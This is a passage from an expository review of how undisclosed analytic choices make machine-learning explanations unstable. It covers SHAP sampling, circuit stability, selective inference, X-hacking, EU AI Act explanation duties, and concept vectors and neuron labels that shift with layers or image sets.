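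The share of comparisons that exceeded the reference value rounded to 0% on every data set when measured by the distance between scores. When measured by the three top-ranked features, it was between 24% and 49% for one type of neural network, depending on the data set. Hwang and colleagues point to near ties between features as a likely reason for the difference.

The choice of reference values also contributes to the contrast. For ten features, the formula gives a lowest reference distance of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, a ten-feature data set of borrowers, explanations based on random background samples were on average 0.006 to 0.010 from an explanation that used all the training data. Two of them would therefore be at most about 0.02 apart on average, so the distance test was very unlikely to detect a problem. The ranking test was much stricter, because its lowest reference value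 for the top three features is about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing one of the three gives 0.5. The ranking test's percentages therefore count every comparison in which the top three differed at all.

That strictness would matter little if only the third and fourth features changed places, but on Give Me Some Credit, the same type of network had a different top feature in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On the two small data sets, the usual top feature kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs. For several models of the borrowers, explanations varied more when the prediction was confident, with a probability above 90% or below 10%, than when the probability was close to 50%.

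More sampling can reduce this kind of error. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes procedures that keep sampling until they can identify the top few features with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They concentrate their sampling on features whose ranks are close. In one example, marital status led by so much that the procedure needed only its first 100 samples for that feature.

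Explanations that agree between runs can still differ from the explanation based on the full data. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background sample with a small set of typical cases found by K-means, a clustering method. The explanations then hardly changed from run to run, but for the borrowers, the top three features differed from those of the full-data explanation in 78% to 90% of comparisons. An error bar calculated from repeated runs would have been narrow and centred on a different answer. Hwang and colleagues note that the smaller background may define a different quantity to estimate. They recommend that analysts report the distribution of explanations over many runs, using measures that account for rank.

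### Circuits as statistical estimates

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applies the same reasoning to circuits, small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Researchers score a connection by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from an altered input and measuring the change in output. They then average the scores over many inputs and keep the highest-scoring connections. The circuit is therefore the result of a chain of sampling, averaging and selection.

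In a small version of GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across inputs was typically about half the average score. With a widely used fast approximation, it often exceeded the average. The researchers then resampled the input data 100 times, repeated the whole search each time and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index. This index divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Across three models and three tasks, it averaged 0.561. It was 0.790 with fresh data of the same kind and 0.799 with rephrased prompts.

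Changing the search settings had a much larger effect. For one task, two combinations of settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections that had three in common, a Jaccard index of 0.086. For another task, circuits with six and nine connections shared one, an index of 0.071. In the first case, the two circuits failed to reproduce the model's output about equally often (20% and 19%), so this common check would not have revealed the difference. Méloux and colleagues suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, and ask researchers to test different settings as well.

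They distinguish instability, which more data could fix, from non-identifiability, which means that several circuits fit the evidence equally well even with unlimited data. Their experiments cannot show how much of the variation comes from each. Their figures also need care when applied to a single prediction, because the exact score for one input and one alteration is a fixed number. Variation in scores across inputs is an error only if the researcher wants to know about inputs in general.

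### Choices without a probability distribution

Software draws a random seed from a known distribution, so an analyst can repeat the draw and measure the error, but a choice between two baselines has no such distribution. In the loan example, case A is retrieved by three of the four specifications that use the zero baseline and one of the four that use the average applicant. An analyst who gives the zero baseline a weight of 80% would report a 65% probability of retrieving A, and an analyst who gives it 20% would report 35%. Nothing about the model or the applicant determines what the weights should be.

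Averaging the explanations doesn't help. The scores (8, 6, 1) and (1, 4.5, 0) average to (4.5, 5.25, 0.5), which puts years in the job first. Because the model is linear, these are exactly the scores for a baseline halfway between the two original baselines. Nobody wanted a comparison with that baseline, which is an applicant who earns $17,500, has spent three months in the job and is half an existing customer.

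An analyst can avoid using weights by reporting a range, as Zhu and colleagues do for leaf values. A narrow range of scores can be useful, but when the final claim is either A or B, the range contains both.

### Errors from selection

A threshold introduces another kind of error because it selects the features with the highest scores, some of which score high partly by chance. An analyst who then tests those features on the same data will tend to overrate them. Statisticians call this "double-dipping", a term Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) use in *si4onnx*.

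Suppose an analyst tests 20 independent features, none with any real effect, at the 5% level. A feature is significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one when there is no real effect, is at most 0.05. The probability that at least one of the 20 features is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The most extreme feature has the lowest p-value, so an analyst who picks out that feature and tests only it also gets a false positive 64% of the time.

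Selective inference corrects for this by computing the p-value only over possible data sets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose that each feature's test score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature has no effect, that the most extreme score is 2.0, and that the next is 1.8. An ordinary test gives the top feature a p-value of 4.6%, which counts as significant. But with the other scores held fixed, that feature had to score above 1.8 or below −1.8 to be selected, which happens 7.2% of the time if it has no effect. The selective p-value is therefore 4.6/7.2, or about 63%. With a score of 3.5, it would have been about 0.6%, which is still significant.

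Shiraishi, Matsukawa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Feature Selection Pipelines by Selective Inference*, apply this to a whole chain that fills in missing values, removes outliers and selects features for a linear model. Their selective p-value is

p = P( |T(Y)| ≥ |T(y)| given M(Y) = M(y), O(Y) = O(y), Q(Y) = Q(y) )

where y is the observed set of outcomes and Y is a random set that could have occurred if the feature had no effect. T is the feature's estimated coefficient, M is the set of selected features, and O is the set of removed outliers. Q is the part of the data that is independent of T. Holding Q fixed makes the calculation manageable, because the data can then vary only along a line, a + bz, with a single unknown number z.

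A program moves along this line and reruns the chain. At each value of z, every stage calculates the interval over which its output stays the same, and later stages narrow that interval. The program keeps all the intervals in which the chain ends with the observed features and outliers. If the feature has no effect, its coefficient follows a normal distribution restricted to those intervals, and the program calculates the p-value from that distribution. In the example with 20 features, the intervals are the values above 1.8 and below −1.8.

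For each setting, Shiraishi and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated data sets with no real effects. The selective test kept false positives to the intended 5%, while a test that ignored the selection did not. On samples of 200 cases from eight real data sets, the selective test found significant effects 40% to 91% of the time, compared with 6% to 15% for a simpler version of selective inference.

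The same approach works for a highlighted region of an image. In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Le Duy and Takeuchi (2023) used a network to classify brain scans and an attribution method to score the pixels. They compared the average brightness of the pixels that scored above a threshold with that of the same area in a healthy person's scan. In a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00, which wrongly suggested an abnormality, while the selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00.

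As in the feature-selection chain, the program varies the data along a line and finds the intervals in which the network highlights the same region. It can do this because the network consists of linear pieces, so each pixel's score changes linearly until the next piece begins. Katsuoka and colleagues explain why simpler corrections fail here. An analyst cannot split a single image into one part for selection and another for testing. Correcting for every region that the network might have highlighted is also infeasible, since an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, which is more than 10³⁰ even for a 10-by-10 image.

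*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) extends selective inference to networks that process graphs, and *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) extends it to features chosen by Shapley values.

The guarantees for the brain scans and the feature-selection chain assume that the data contain normally distributed noise whose size researchers know or can estimate from separate data. This assumption may be reasonable for a brain scan but is harder to apply to a loan applicant whose income the bank knows exactly. The tests also concern the data more than the model. A low selective p-value for a highlighted region shows that the tissue differs from healthy tissue, but the network may have classified the scan for some other reason.

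Selective inference also corrects only for the path that led to the selection, not for other paths the analyst might have taken. Shiraishi and colleagues could let a program choose the best of 32 pipelines and still calculate a valid p-value because they had fixed the list and the rule for choosing in advance. An analyst who picks a noise level by looking at several maps follows no rule that a program could repeat on other data. A program also cannot correct for the choices Gelman and Loken described, which an analyst would have made only if the data had looked different, or for a deliberate search for a wanted explanation. Two analysts who follow different fixed pipelines may select different features, each with a valid selective p-value below 5%. Both control their false positive rate, but the person asking for an explanation still receives two different reasons.

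## The view that undisclosed choices disqualify an explanation as justification

On this view, an explanation fails as a justification if another valid analysis would have given a different reason and the recipient is not told, even if every calculation behind it is correct. The failure to disclose matters more than how much the reasons differ. People who receive one reason for a decision rarely learn that another was possible. A developer who explains a prediction to find a bug can rerun the analysis with other settings, but a bank that explains a refusal is justifying its decision to someone who cannot.

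The weak form of this view is that the bank must disclose its choices. In the strong form, nobody should use such an explanation as a justification when the explainer has an interest in the answer, as a bank does if one reason is more likely than another to bring a complaint. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) state the strong form in the title of their paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*.

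How much an explanation is worth depends partly on choices the reader cannot see. Suppose a reader knows that the bank had eight specifications, and thinks it equally likely that all eight retrieve case A or that only one does. If the bank picks a specification at random and reports A, the probability that all eight agree rises from 50% to 1/(1 + ⅛), or 89%. If the bank keeps trying specifications until one retrieves A, it will report A in either situation, so the probability stays at 50%. The applicant receives the same letter either way, and so cannot tell from it which probability applies.

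### Searching for a preferred explanation

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, measured how easy it can be to search through models of similar accuracy until one gives the desired explanation. They named this X-hacking after p-hacking, the search for a significant result that Simmons and colleagues had simulated. An X-hacker does not tamper with the model or the explanation method, but leaves the alternatives unreported. An earlier version of the work, *X Hacking* (Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues, 2024), called this "lying through omission".

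The experiments used 23 public data sets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. For each one, the researchers trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with default settings and noted which feature had the highest average SHAP score. They then let an automated tool try other models for an hour and examined the ones that were more accurate than the forest. In about a third of the data sets, the feature stayed in the top three in all of these models, while in a similar share it fell out of the top three in nearly all of them.

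A search that targeted the explanation from the start was faster. Within an hour, it found an accurate enough model with the feature outside the top three for 15 of the 23 data sets. The median time for those 15 was 47 seconds, and the slowest, a data set on credit, took 55 minutes. In a longer test on 92 features, however, 12 hours of searching produced no defensible model for 20 of them. The direction of an effect could change as well as its size. In heart disease data, several models more accurate than the forest reversed the apparent effect of height.

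When features carry overlapping information, models that predict equally well can receive different explanations. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ then make identical predictions, but interventional SHAP attributes the first model's predictions entirely to x₁ and the second's entirely to x₂. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could change the sign of a feature's scores without losing accuracy only when other features carried the same information.

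These results show that the opportunity exists, but Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of anyone using it in practice. Their main measure was a feature's average importance over 100 test cases, although they point out that an analyst could search for a model that gives one applicant the desired score. The required accuracy was also fairly low, since a random forest with default settings may be much less accurate than the best available model.

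They propose two ways to detect X-hacking. A reviewer with access to the raw data could run many plausible analyses, plot the scores as a histogram, and check whether the reported score falls in the extreme tails, which would be suspicious. A reviewer could also compare the analyst's code with the published description or with normal practice in the field, by drawing each analysis as a network of steps and counting the changes needed to turn one into the other.

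A reviewer could use the histogram to detect an analyst who reports a rare result, but not one who chooses between common results. The loan example splits evenly between cases A and B, so a bank could pick whichever it liked without its result falling in a tail of the histogram. The histogram also depends on which analyses the reviewer includes, and Sharma and colleagues admit that these may not be representative.

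### Choices made before the explanation

X-hacking swaps one model for another, but an explanation can change a lot even when the model stays the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied ordinary ways of preparing data, such as replacing exact ages with age ranges. They used US census data for Virginia to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance.

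For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature when the explanation used exact ages, with a score of 0.99, but only the fifth most important when it used age ranges, with a score of 0.37. The researchers had not retrained the model, and the scores still pointed to the same prediction. Merging racial categories also had a large effect, and in one case reduced the importance of race to nearly zero.

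In separate experiments, the researchers retrained the model on data that grouped age into ranges. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings, and it often fell three to five places when it had been the top feature. The income data has only eight features, but the rankings are longer because the software splits a feature such as occupation into one column per category. These shifts in age's rank are weaker evidence about explanations, because the retrained model may actually use age less.

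A common check would have missed most of this. The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if its scores added up to the class the model originally predicted. Even when they deliberately chose age ranges to make age look unimportant, at least 88% of explanations passed, and for race at least 98% did. The test is lenient because two explanations can lead to the same predicted class while giving completely different reasons for it.

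The study bears on the strong form because the person explaining a model may not control how the data is prepared. Hwang, Bell and colleagues imagine a vendor that builds a model and an auditor who checks it for discrimination. The auditor can query the model and compute SHAP scores, but receives the data only after the vendor has prepared it. The vendor's choices could therefore lead an honest auditor with a sound method to report that age hardly matters.

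The choice can also be the range of models that the analyst trains. In the study of gene panels, Bensmail found that a report averaged over many regularisation strengths typically shared 41 of its 50 genes with one of the fitted models. The analyst's grid, meaning the list of strengths to try, largely determined which model that was. Across 350 researchers, simulated without a preference for any particular gene, the rank correlation between the centre of the grid and the strength used in the closest model was 0.92.

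Bensmail then rebuilt a published workflow and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. This time the averaged panel did not closely match any single model's top list. The closest list contained 23 of the 50 genes, and no gene appeared in all 20 lists. These explanations average over groups of patients, so the figures do not describe single predictions, but the same grid would come before any explanation of a single patient's diagnosis.

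### Cheap analyses

Until recently, trying many defensible analyses took a lot of work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave this work to AI agents built on four language models. In each run, an agent received a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It cleaned the data, chose a statistical method and wrote a report without human help. One of the three tasks was to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty-nine human teams had already studied that question with the same data; 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

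The agents also disagreed, even across the 3,303 of 4,946 runs that a separate AI auditor accepted as methodologically valid. On a question about television news and political views, the accepted runs differed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Differences in the question cannot explain this, because the researchers had fixed the estimand for every agent.

The prompt also affected the conclusions, modestly when it told an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and a lot when it told the agent to look for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the task. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most confirmation-seeking prompt, compared with 23% for the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in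 support but did not close it.

The agents were testing hypotheses about data, not explaining a model's predictions, so the percentages do not apply to explanations of predictions. But running many alternative analyses has probably become easier there too. Suppose one in ten honest analyses supports a claim. An analyst who runs 22 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), and can then report only that one. The same 22 runs, reported in full, would on average show about two in favour and 20 against. When analyses are easy to run, it is as easy to map the alternatives as to report selectively. Bertran and colleagues therefore want anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis to include the spread of alternative results and the exact prompts.

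For a small model like the one in the loan example, running all eight defensible specifications would take less than a second. This weakens the argument a bank could once have made for not disclosing its choices, that it was impractical to run every defensible specification for every applicant.

### Legal duties to explain

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces, gives some people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. That list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for "clear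 and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where other EU law already provides the same right, as the later paragraphs in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* set out.

The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation that, under Annex IV, describes the system's general logic and key design choices, with the reasons for them. The amended Article 11, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the documentation to contain at least the elements in Annex IV, but lets smaller firms supply them in a simplified form. The documentation is meant to let national authorities and assessment bodies check compliance, so it does not disclose the design choices to a refused applicant.

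Neither Article 86 nor Annex IV requires a bank to use SHAP or any other particular explanation method, to name a baseline, or to report what other specifications would have given. The law therefore requires less than the weak form of this view does. How much less depends on what "meaningful" turns out to require. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the EU issue guidelines on this.

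The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 86 and Annex IV unchanged but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Explanation under Article 86 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |
| Annex IV documentation for systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex IV documentation for AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

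It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, outside the chapter that the amendment postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a bank put a scoring system into service before the new date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards that could supply more detail are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

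### Objections

Most of the variation between explanations can arise without a dishonest analyst. The AI agents given a neutral prompt disagreed with each other, and genes went missing from the reports of Bensmail's simulated researchers even though the researchers had no preference for particular genes. A critic can fairly object that talk of hacking makes an ordinary technical problem sound like misconduct.

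This is a good defence of analysts, but it does not help the person who receives the letter, who cannot tell whether the bank picked its specification innocently or searched for one that suited it. The strong form avoids this problem because it depends on the bank's interests instead of its intentions. Conflict-of-interest rules likewise bar a judge from hearing a relative's case, whether or not the judge would have been fair.

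Another objection is that every expert judgement involves choices. A surveyor who values a house chooses which recent sales to compare it with, and nobody expects a list of the sales left out. If undisclosed choices disqualified a justification, few justifications would remain. The comparison is apt, but a homeowner can hire a second surveyor, whereas an applicant refused by a bank cannot run the bank's model. Independent access to the model would reduce this difference, but an auditor would also need the raw data to eliminate it, because a vendor can alter the data beforehand.

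The strong form can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If the bank is not allowed to use an explanation chain, it needs another way to justify a refusal. For the loan model, it could publish the weights and the passing mark of 8, and an applicant could check the result by hand. A large neural network has no such summary, so the applicant might get no reason at all. The bank would have to either make decisions that nobody can question or give up the network, which may be what some supporters of the strong form want.

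The weak form requires less work but may achieve little. Suppose the bank discloses that it used a baseline of zero, a 50% threshold and raw distances. An expert can now reproduce the result, but the disclosure does not show that half of the eight specifications retrieve the other case. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist has the same limit, because it documents one analysis thoroughly. To be useful to the applicant, the disclosure would also have to include the results of the other specifications.

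### Pre-registration

Pre-registration is a partial remedy for undisclosed choices. A researcher files an analysis plan before seeing the data, so that readers can check whether the published analysis followed it. Sharma and colleagues think this could work against X-hacking if the plan covers all the models and settings that an automated search could try.

For a single prediction, the bank would have to register the plan before the application arrives, because once it has scored the applicant, it can work out which reason each specification would give. A plan registered in advance and applied to everyone would stop the bank from choosing a baseline to suit a particular applicant. An auditor could later rerun the plan and compare the result with the letter. The plan would have to start with data preparation, because if it started with the attribution stage, the bank could still decide how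 to group ages.

A detailed plan can leave very little room for undisclosed choices to change a conclusion. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI agents one human team's documented method from the red-card study and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The resulting estimates clustered around the team's own, and the team's undocumented decisions did not change the conclusion. This result covers one method for one question, and undisclosed choices may matter more under other plans.

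Analysts also encounter cases they did not foresee when writing their plans. With a zero baseline and a 50% threshold, an applicant with an income of 3, two years in the job and an existing account has scores of 6, 6 and 1, so no feature passes. Unless the plan has a rule for this, the analyst must improvise after seeing the case, which pre-registration was supposed to prevent.

Even if the plan is complete, the bank's interests can still affect which plan it chooses. The bank could try all eight specifications on its thousands of past applications, register the one whose reasons bring the fewest complaints, and then follow that plan exactly in every letter.

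In a scientific study, pre-registration also protects a stated error rate, such as a 5% rate of false positives. Here there is no error rate to protect, because the loan applicant and the model are fixed and the registered specification gives the same answer every time. If the specification retrieves case A, the applicant can be confident that the bank did not choose A for this letter. To establish whether the other seven specifications agree, the bank would have had to register all eight, along with the share that must agree before it may state a reason.

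## Whether layers, example sets and thresholds change what a feature seems to mean

An undisclosed choice matters less if it affects only how detailed a reason is. Between the attribution and the final claim, an analyst often has to name something inside the model, such as a layer that represents "stripes" or a neuron (a single unit of a network) that responds to "plants". If another layer, set of examples or threshold would have given "potted plants" instead of "plants", both names can be right. If it would have given "horses" instead of "chairs", the choice changes the meaning, and the final claim will probably change too.

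The four views disagree most about changes in what a feature seems to mean. An error bar can represent a loss of detail, but it makes little sense for a switch from chairs to horses. People who think the two names answer different questions have to identify those questions, and people who expect tests to settle the matter need a test that favours one name. People who object to undisclosed choices consider such a switch more serious than a loss of detail.

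### Concept vectors in different layers

A concept activation vector represents a human concept as a direction in one layer of a network. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects images with stripes and a comparison set, usually of random images. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them:

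a · v + b > 0 for striped images, and a · v + b ≤ 0 for the others

Here a is the list of activations, b is a constant and v is the concept activation vector, which points towards the striped side of the boundary.

The analyst then measures how the prediction responds to a small step along v. If h is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a score for one class, such as "zebra", the sensitivity score for an input x is

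S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

A positive S means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that image. Researchers often report the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images with a positive S, and compare it with the result for vectors trained on random images.

The sign of a concept's score can change with the layer an analyst chooses, even when the network, concept and images stay the same. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows this using Elements, a set of artificial images in which the shapes, colours and textures that define each class are known. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The concept vectors recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer, so poor classifiers were not the cause. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs,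 scores from a late layer suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores from earlier layers suggested that stripes had no effect.

The chain rule shows how the signs can differ. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors in an earlier and a later layer, and J the Jacobian of the layers between them. A small step along v₁ moves the later activations in the direction Jv₁. With ∇h now the gradient at the later layer, the two sensitivity scores are

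S₁ = ∇h · Jv₁ and S₂ = ∇h · v₂

The signs must agree if Jv₁ and v₂ point the same way, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose ∇h = (2, −1), Jv₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 3). The scores are 2 and −1, although the angle between Jv₁ and v₂ is only about 72 degrees.

Nicolson and colleagues also proved that a vector v₁ in one layer and a vector in a later layer can have exactly the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly plus a pattern that repeats with each step along v₁. Ordinary networks are unlikely to do this. For example, moving a ReLU's input from −2 to −1 leaves its output at zero, while moving it from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1, so no single step in the next layer can match both. Even when the researchers searched for the best match to a "striped" vector, some error remained. But the ordinary "striped" vectors in the two layers matched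 each other better than random vectors did.

They suggest that each layer holds a different version of the concept, since later layers generally represent more complex patterns. If so, both scores are correct, and the word "striped" is too coarse to distinguish the two versions.

Opposite signs can also arise when the model ignores the concept. Suppose a layer's activations (a₁, a₂) are (1, 1) for every image with a cross and (0, 0) for every image without one. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the two groups perfectly. If the class score is a₁ − a₂, it is zero with or without a cross, but its sensitivity is 1 along (1, 0) and −1 along (0, 1). A vector that separates the groups therefore shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but doesn't show that the prediction depends on it.

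Layers usually agreed in these experiments. Nicolson and colleagues measured consistency as |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers in which the concept scored above random vectors. An even split gives 0, a three-to-one split gives 0.5 and full agreement gives 1. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the photographs. Layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for the photographs, but at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively.

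Agreement between layers does not guarantee that a feature is named correctly. Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested vectors for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. Many of the scores were consistent across layers and matched what experts would expect. But with random comparison images, the vectors recognised the medical concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Using comparison images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" then resembled the one for "irregular vascular structures" more than any other, perhaps because the two shared comparison images. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors gave meaningful scores.

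Accuracy could not determine which layer to use either. Some skin photographs include a ruler, which a model might wrongly use as a clue. The "ruler" vector influenced the melanoma prediction positively in one layer and negatively in another, although the two layers' vectors differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Merging the layers

One response is to remove the choice of layer. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) compresses the vectors from all layers to a common length, trains a network to bring vectors for the same concept closer together, and merges them into one. It then converts the merged vector back into a version for each layer and computes the usual scores. The table gives the results for the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, an image network. The standard deviation measures how much the score varied between layers.

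| Concept | Separate vectors: mean | Standard deviation | Merged vector: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.185 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.232 | 0.503 | 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.019 |

Merging the vectors also reduced the effect of an attack on a single layer. When the researchers altered the example images to make "dotted" seem important for zebras, the score in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with separate vectors, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the merged vector.

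The smaller spread is weak evidence that the layers share one meaning, because the training penalises differences between the layers' scores. By default, this penalty has three times the weight of the term that keeps the merged vector close to the originals. When He and colleagues removed the terms that preserve the original vectors, the scores for "striped" collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer. The layers then agreed, but a score of 0.5 means that stripes raise the zebra score for only half the images, which is useless as an explanation.

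Merging also replaces the choice of layer with other choices, such as the weights. Depending on the weights, the average score for "striped" ranged from 0.51, which suggests no consistent effect, to 0.84, which suggests a strong one. The researchers regard the lower scores for "dotted" and "zigzagged" as an improvement because they consider these concepts irrelevant to zebras, but GoogleNet may have learned to associate them with zebras. A reader who sees only the merged score cannot tell whether the original layers disagreed. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers, and an analyst who merges them could still report the separate scores.

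### Text collections and neuron 221

Analysts also name neurons by looking for a pattern in the examples that activate them most, much as Dong and colleagues inferred a reason from ten retrieved photographs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how strongly the name can depend on the source of the examples. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and examined neurons in its final layer. The sentences from the question site Quora that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

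None of these names is a more detailed version of another. Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons the researchers examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the layout of BERT's embeddings. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. Neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, so the top ten often share a topic whether or not the neuron responds to it. Consistent with this, pairs of annotators found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 80% of neurons and 14% of random sets of sentences. The annotators' habits also contributed, since one found 1.6 patterns per direction and another found 0.56.

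Some neurons had a stable association with particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words whose frequency steadily rose or fell as a neuron's activation increased. By chance, 1.7% of neuron–word pairs would show such a trend in a single data set, and almost none would in all four. The actual figures were 23% to 30% in single data sets and 1.9% in all four. Neurons can therefore have general meanings, although lists of top examples are a poor way to find them. The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several data sets.

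One collection may be more relevant than the others to a given prediction. If BERT is classifying a Quora question, an analyst has good reason to ask what neuron 221 responds to among such questions, and "songs" is a reasonable answer. A problem arises when the last stage turns this into "the model detected a song" and applies it to a case from Wikipedia.

### Labelled images, chairs and horses

Image researchers often use people's labels instead of looking for patterns themselves. The NetDissect method finds the image regions that strongly activate a neuron, compares them with regions that people have labelled, and names the neuron after the best match. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied it to one scene classifier with two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The scores in brackets are Jaccard indexes, which measure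 how much the active and labelled regions overlap.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 185 | Chair (0.077) | Horse (0.153) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |

For neuron 9, the second image set only added detail, but for neurons 185 and 257 it changed the meaning. The paper's main text reports very different names for 60 of 123 neurons, but its supplement lists 69.

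Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether neuron 185 responds to both chairs and horses, with each image set revealing only one of these responses. They scored each name on the other image set. "Horse" scored 0.014 on ADE20k and "chair" scored 0.011 on Pascal, well below the 0.04 that the method requires to assign a name. The same was true of all but seven of the 69 neurons. Chairs appear in 13.5% of the Pascal images and 16.7% of the ADE20k images, so a shortage of chairs cannot explain the result.

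The low scores suggest another reason the label changed. "Chair" scored 0.077, meaning that more than 92% of the combined area was either active or part of a chair, but not both. "Chair" was a poor description from the start, so a slightly better match was enough to replace it.

The image set also changed the explanations of predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the classifier's output from the labelled objects in each image. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. This method can only use labelled concepts, and the images also differ between the sets. Pascal's bedrooms, for example, often have a person or an animal on the bed. The researchers recommend choosing labelled images that resemble the model's training data, which would rule out some sets but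 could still leave several.

They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each image set. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept averaged only about 0.09. This is weaker evidence of a change in meaning, because two vectors can detect a concept equally well and still point in different directions, as in the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### From activations to yes or no

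An activation is a number, but to compare it with a label an analyst needs a yes or a no. A top-α cut chooses a threshold T that a share α of all activations exceed:

P(a > T) = α

Every activation above T counts as "yes" and every other one as "no".

Suppose a neuron has activations of 9 and 8 on two regions that show horses, between 4 and 5 on four regions that show chairs, and 1 on four regions that show neither. With α = 20%, only the horses count as "yes", so the Jaccard index is 1 for "horse" and 0 for "chair". With α = 60%, the chairs count too, and the index is 2/6 for "horse" and 4/6 for "chair", so the looser threshold changes the neuron's label from "horse" to "chair".

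The name changes completely because the method keeps only the best match. An analyst who described everything above the threshold would go from "horses" to "horses or chairs", which is less specific but does not contradict the first description. InversionView, a method for reading the information in an activation, takes this second approach. It collects the inputs whose activations lie within a distance ε of the one being explained, and the analyst looks for what those inputs have in common. In a network that counts letters, the words collected with a small ε might all contain exactly three e's, while those collected with a larger ε might contain two, three or four, so the analyst would have to make a weaker claim.

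This follows because every input within the smaller distance is also within the larger one, so anything true of all the inputs in the larger set is true of all those in the smaller set. The guarantee does not hold if the analyst instead names the most common pattern, which can differ between the two sets.

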